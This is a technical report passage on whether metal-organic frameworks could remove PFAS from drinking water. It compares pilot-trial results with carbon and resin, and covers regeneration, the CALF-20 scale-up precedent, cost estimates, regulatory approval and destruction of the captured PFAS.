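The company AVANTech packed 2 grams of the MIL-101 grains into a narrow tube and pumped 60 litres of tap water through it over eight days. The water came from Columbia, South Carolina, and had stood overnight to lose its chlorine. The grains removed about 65% of the PFOS on the first day and 39% by the end. If the incoming water held close to the intended 10,000 nanograms of PFOS per litre, the first day's output still contained about 3,500 nanograms per litre.

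Motkuri and colleagues point out that the bed was still adsorbing PFOS at the end, but about a third of the PFOS passed through from the start. This suggests that the water moved too fast. The tube's dimensions imply that the water spent only about 45 seconds in the bed, compared with the ten minutes common for carbon. Slower flow might have given a much better result. Technical problems kept the researchers from completing a comparison with carbon, so the trial does not show whether the MOF was better or worse.

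A MOF would need a side-by-side trial like the one Jarvis and colleagues ran. For nine months they passed the same three waters through activated carbon, a surface-modified clay and an ion-exchange resin. They added ten PFAS to the two that were surface waters, including 200 nanograms per litre of PFOS, 120 of PFBS and 132 of GenX. The clay is also a fairly new adsorbent, so its results are a useful benchmark for a MOF.

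| | Activated carbon | Modified clay | Ion-exchange resin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Bed volumes treated | About 10,000 | About 20,000 | About 17,000 |
| PFBS first appears | About 1,200 | About 15,000, surface waters | Not during the trial |
| GenX first appears | About 1,200 in lowland water, 3,000–5,000 in upland water | About 12,000 in upland water | Accounts differ |
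| PFOS first appears | Accounts differ | Not during the trial | Not during the trial |

The report on the trial contradicts itself in two places. It says that PFOS never appeared in any treated water, but also that PFOS and PFBS broke through the carbon at the same time in groundwater. It also reports no GenX breakthrough on the resin in one passage, but full saturation in lowland water in another. The main result for PFBS is still clear, because the resin held it for at least 14 times as many bed volumes as the carbon did, with half the contact time.

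A MOF for PFBS therefore has to beat resin, not just carbon, the material Kemira and CuspAI emphasise in their comparison. There may be more room for improvement on short carboxylic acids. None of the three materials removed the four-carbon acid PFBA for long, and in most cases it broke through before 3,000 bed volumes. But PFBA was not one of the project's targets.

The trial also shows how little PFAS an adsorbent holds in actual use. In lowland water, the carbon held 1.5 micrograms of PFBS per gram at the end of the trial. A MOF's record laboratory capacity for PFBS is more than 500,000 times higher.

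Engineers would like to avoid waiting months for each result. For carbon, they use a rapid small-scale column test, in which they grind the grains and shorten the contact time according to this rule:

short contact time / full contact time = (small grain size / full grain size)^(2 − x)

The value of x depends on how grain size affects the speed at which PFAS diffuses inside the grain. If the speed stays the same, x is 0, and a test using grains a tenth as wide simulates a year of operation in less than four days. If the speed falls in proportion to grain size, x is 1, and the test takes about five weeks. Pumps & Systems notes that this test has not been validated for materials other than carbon. It is particularly awkward for MOF grains, because grinding them could break the binder and expose crystals that water would otherwise reach slowly.

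Even for carbon, small tests can overestimate how much water the material can treat before PFAS breaks through. In earlier bench tests at Cranfield, PFAS with more than six carbons broke through at 10,000 to 13,000 bed volumes. In the pilot trial, PFOA appeared after 1,200 bed volumes in lowland water and 5,000 in the other two waters. The difference may partly come from how each study defined breakthrough.

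A long pilot trial on the actual source water is therefore hard to replace. *Variable PFAS removal by adsorbent media with sufficient prediction of breakthrough* (Pannu, Huang and Plumlee, 2024) reports tests of one alternative adsorbent and five resins on groundwater for up to 19 months. Testing five MOFs for that long one after another would take Kemira nearly eight years, so it would have to test them in parallel and make enough of each to do so.

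### Regeneration

Operators can regenerate an adsorbent by heating it or by washing out the PFAS with a solvent. Heat works for carbon, but many MOFs collapse above 300 °C, according to Yu and colleagues. Most MOF studies therefore use a solvent, and the MOFs typically keep 80 to 95% of their capacity over three to five cycles.

The wash must break two kinds of attraction. Salt supplies negative ions that displace the head of the PFAS molecule, and alcohol dissolves its water-repelling tail. Yang and Yu compared water, alcohols, acid, alkali and a salt-alcohol mixture, and chose 1% ammonium chloride in methanol. The first wash recovered 98.5% of the PFOS, but the seventh recovered 84.5%.

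Over those seven cycles, removal in the next use fell from 99.2% to 85.8%. In litres per gram, which matters more in a filter, performance fell from 413 to about 20. If the decline was equally steep at each step, all seven uses together would treat only about two and a half times as much water as the first use alone. A bed in drinking water, with far less PFOS, might age more slowly. But because a small drop in the percentage removed can accompany a large drop in litres per gram, a reuse test should measure the concentration left in the water as well as the percentage removed.

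Washing a used material so it can be reused can introduce a new contaminant. Lee and colleagues describe a version of MOF-808 with an acid added to its nodes. PFOA displaces the acid during treatment, and soaking the used MOF in more of the acid reverses the exchange. The material removed nearly all the PFOA in at least three runs, but the acid could escape into the treated water, which they consider a limitation for industrial use.

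Methanol is also flammable and toxic, so a utility would probably not keep large amounts beside its drinking-water filters. It could send the used MOF to a central plant, much as utilities now send carbon to Kemira. This would suit Kemira's existing business, although the plant would need washing equipment instead of furnaces.

### The precedent of CALF-20

CALF-20 consists of zinc, oxalate and triazolate, a small ring with three nitrogen atoms. George Shimizu's group at the University of Calgary developed it. *Advances in chemistry of CALF-20, a metal–organic framework for industrial gas applications* (Drwęska, Roztocki and Janiak, 2025) traces its structure and synthesis to a 2014 patent. The group patented a large-scale synthesis in 2019 and published its main scientific paper in 2021. By then the Canadian company Svante had tested the material on exhaust gas from a cement plant near Vancouver,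 where it removed up to 95% of the carbon dioxide. The research had taken eight years by that point, according to the University of Calgary (2021).

The chemical company BASF then spent about two years scaling up production and reached several hundred tonnes a year in 2023, as Jasi reports in *BASF commercially produces metal-organic frameworks for CO2 capture in world first*. The price is not public. Svante estimated in a 2021 Business Wire announcement that one cement plant needs about 200 tonnes. Tarragona's water consortium uses more than five times that weight of carbon.

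Simple chemistry helped make production easier. The first synthesis took five days at 120 °C, but the bulk process uses zinc oxalate and triazole in methanol, and another group has since made the powder in six minutes at room temperature. The synthesis of a PFAS adsorbent with an elaborate fluorinated linker would be harder to simplify this much. But BASF offers to make customised MOFs at several sites, according to its *Metal-organic frameworks (MOFs)*, so Kemira would not have to build a factory from scratch.

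Most of the nine years came after chemists had the structure, and a faster computer search would not have shortened that stage much. At the same pace, a framework for removing PFAS that Kemira first makes in 2027 would reach large-scale production in about 2036, five years after the latest US compliance date EPA has proposed.

A PFAS adsorbent is also harder to regenerate than one used for carbon capture, because its target is so dilute that it has to bind far more strongly. CALF-20 binds carbon dioxide with only about 39 kilojoules per mole, so steam can release the gas, and the material has withstood more than 450,000 steam cycles. If each cycle captured just 1 millimole per gram, a kilogram would collect about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide over its life, which would spread a high price over a large amount of captured gas. Most of the reuse tests that Yu and colleagues list for MOFs that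 adsorb PFAS covered ten cycles or fewer.

CALF-20 also works partly because little water enters its pores. It still takes up carbon dioxide at moderate humidity, but none above 70% relative humidity. In a drinking-water filter, the pores are always wet. So CALF-20 is good evidence that industry can make a MOF by the hundred tonnes, but little evidence that one can capture PFAS from tap water.

### How much water a kilogram has to treat

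Yu and colleagues cite projected production costs for four MOFs at 2,500 tonnes a year, several times the known output of CALF-20. The MOFs would cost $35 to $71 per kilogram if made in organic solvents, and $13 to $36 if made in water or by grinding. Yu and colleagues also cite a full-scale carbon system that treated PFAS-contaminated water for €0.02 to €0.10 per cubic metre, depending on the treatment target and how long the carbon lasted.

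A carbon bed that lasts 50,000 bed volumes treats about 100 cubic metres per kilogram, and one that lasts 10,000 treats about 20. If the longer life goes with the lower cost per cubic metre, the cost is €2 per kilogram of carbon in both cases (100 × €0.02 or 20 × €0.10). If we count a dollar as a euro, since the ranges are much wider than the difference between the currencies, a MOF that a utility uses once would have to treat 6.5 to 36 times as much water per kilogram as carbon.

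Regeneration changes the multiple to:

multiple = (P + (n − 1) × R) / (2 × n)

P is the price of the MOF per kilogram, n is the number of uses, and R is the cost per kilogram of each regeneration. There seems to be no published figure for R, so the table uses €1 and €5 as examples. It also assumes that each wash fully regenerates the MOF.

| MOF price per kilogram | Used once | Ten uses, €1 per wash | Ten uses, €5 per wash |
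|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.5 times | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 36 | 18 times | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 71 | 36 times | 4.0 times | 5.8 times |

As the number of uses grows, the purchase price matters less and the multiple approaches R/2. If a wash costs €5, the multiple would therefore stay above 2.5 however long the MOF lasted. If each wash restored as little as in Yang and Yu's test, the benefit would be far smaller than in the table.

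The target also depends on why the utility replaces its carbon. If the carbon lasts 50,000 bed volumes, each kilogram of a single-use MOF at $36 would have to treat 1,800 cubic metres of water, but only 180 if GenX forces a change at 5,000. Yang and Yu's iron MOF reached about 413 cubic metres per kilogram for PFOS in ultrapure water and above 80 in tap water. A MOF could therefore pay for itself first at sites where short-chain PFAS are the problem, if it holds them well.

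The estimate leaves out several things. The carbon figure may include costs other than the carbon itself, which would raise the multiple. Grains cost more than powder, and a long-lived bed has more time to leach. A faster MOF could work in smaller vessels, which would lower the multiple. Yu and colleagues conclude that carbon and resin remain more practical for large volumes, because nobody has published the cost of a framework adsorbent per cubic metre of water treated.

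### Approval for drinking water

In the United States, most states require materials that touch drinking water to meet the NSF/ANSI/CAN 61 standard. An accredited laboratory soaks the material in test water and measures what leaches out. By default, a single product may contribute no more than a tenth of the legal limit for a regulated contaminant. The US limit for chromium is 100 micrograms per litre, so a product may add no more than 10. The laboratory would also have to identify any linker, binder or leftover solvent in the water and judge its toxicity, which takes longer for a molecule that nobody has studied.

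The standard covers safety but not how well the material removes PFAS. State regulators assess removal separately when they approve a treatment plant. Some states have their own rules for pilot tests, and the *PFAS Treatment Evaluation Framework for Approaching Permit Plan Approval* (2025) surveys them.

The European Union is introducing common rules for pipes, tanks and fittings from 31 December 2026, but filter media fall under a separate article of the Drinking Water Directive. They must not endanger health, contaminate the water, spoil its taste or encourage microbes to grow. Member states check this themselves, using European standards where these exist. Activated carbon has such a standard, but MOFs do not appear to, so Kemira might need to show that its material complies in each country separately. Britain has its own approval system, and Jarvis and colleagues list confirmed approval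 among the conditions for using any new adsorbent there.

A new MOF may also need registration as a chemical. The EU requires this from one tonne a year, with more safety data at higher tonnages. US law requires a manufacturer to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new substance. These steps are routine for a chemicals company, but each needs a fixed recipe. If Kemira changed the linker or binder after approval, it might have to repeat much of the testing.

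### Destroying the captured PFAS

An adsorbent concentrates PFAS without breaking it down. Suppose a kilogram of MOF treats 100 cubic metres of water containing 100 nanograms of PFAS per litre, and so collects 10 milligrams. Washing the MOF with 10 litres of methanol would give a liquid with 1 milligram per litre, 10,000 times the original concentration. This is useful because destruction suits small, concentrated volumes, while adsorption suits large, dilute ones, according to the Government of Jersey's *PFAS Panel Public Meeting* (2025).

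Used carbon is usually burned, according to Science News Explores' *New materials yank 'forever chemicals' from water*. Incinerators for fluorinated waste generally run at about 1,100 °C. The fluorine leaves mainly as hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas that the plant has to neutralise, and incomplete burning can release smaller fluorinated molecules. Carbon reactivation furnaces run cooler, but an afterburner treats the gases they give off. A MOF would not survive either process. Yang and Yu's MOF began to decompose at about 420 °C, and about a third of its weight remained as residue at 800 °C, so an operator would also have to dispose of the metal left behind.

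Several newer methods break down PFAS in liquids, including the solution left after regeneration. Hydrothermal alkaline treatment heats the liquid under pressure with a strong base. Supercritical water oxidation adds oxygen to water above 374 °C and 221 times atmospheric pressure, where organic molecules and oxygen mix freely and react quickly. Electrochemical oxidation strips electrons from PFAS at an electrode. Some ultraviolet methods produce free electrons that attack the carbon-fluorine bond. Methanol would interfere with many of these reactions or use up the oxygen, so an operator would probably distil it off first and reuse it.

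In the small-scale graphene-oxide study, researchers captured PFOA on the adsorbent, washed it off, concentrated it and broke it down with light and a catalyst. At a much larger scale, the company Claros treated groundwater from Lake Elmo, Minnesota, with ultraviolet light. SelectScience's *Claros demonstrates ≥99.99% PFAS destruction in groundwater from MPCA Lake Elmo site* gives the company's own figures, including a drop of about 88% in total organic fluorine. The gap between 99.99% and 88% suggests that some fluorine remained in organic molecules that were not among the PFAS the laboratory measured. A utility that wants to know whether its captured PFAS has been fully destroyed should therefore ask for a fluorine balance, which compares the fluorine that went in with the fluoride that came out.
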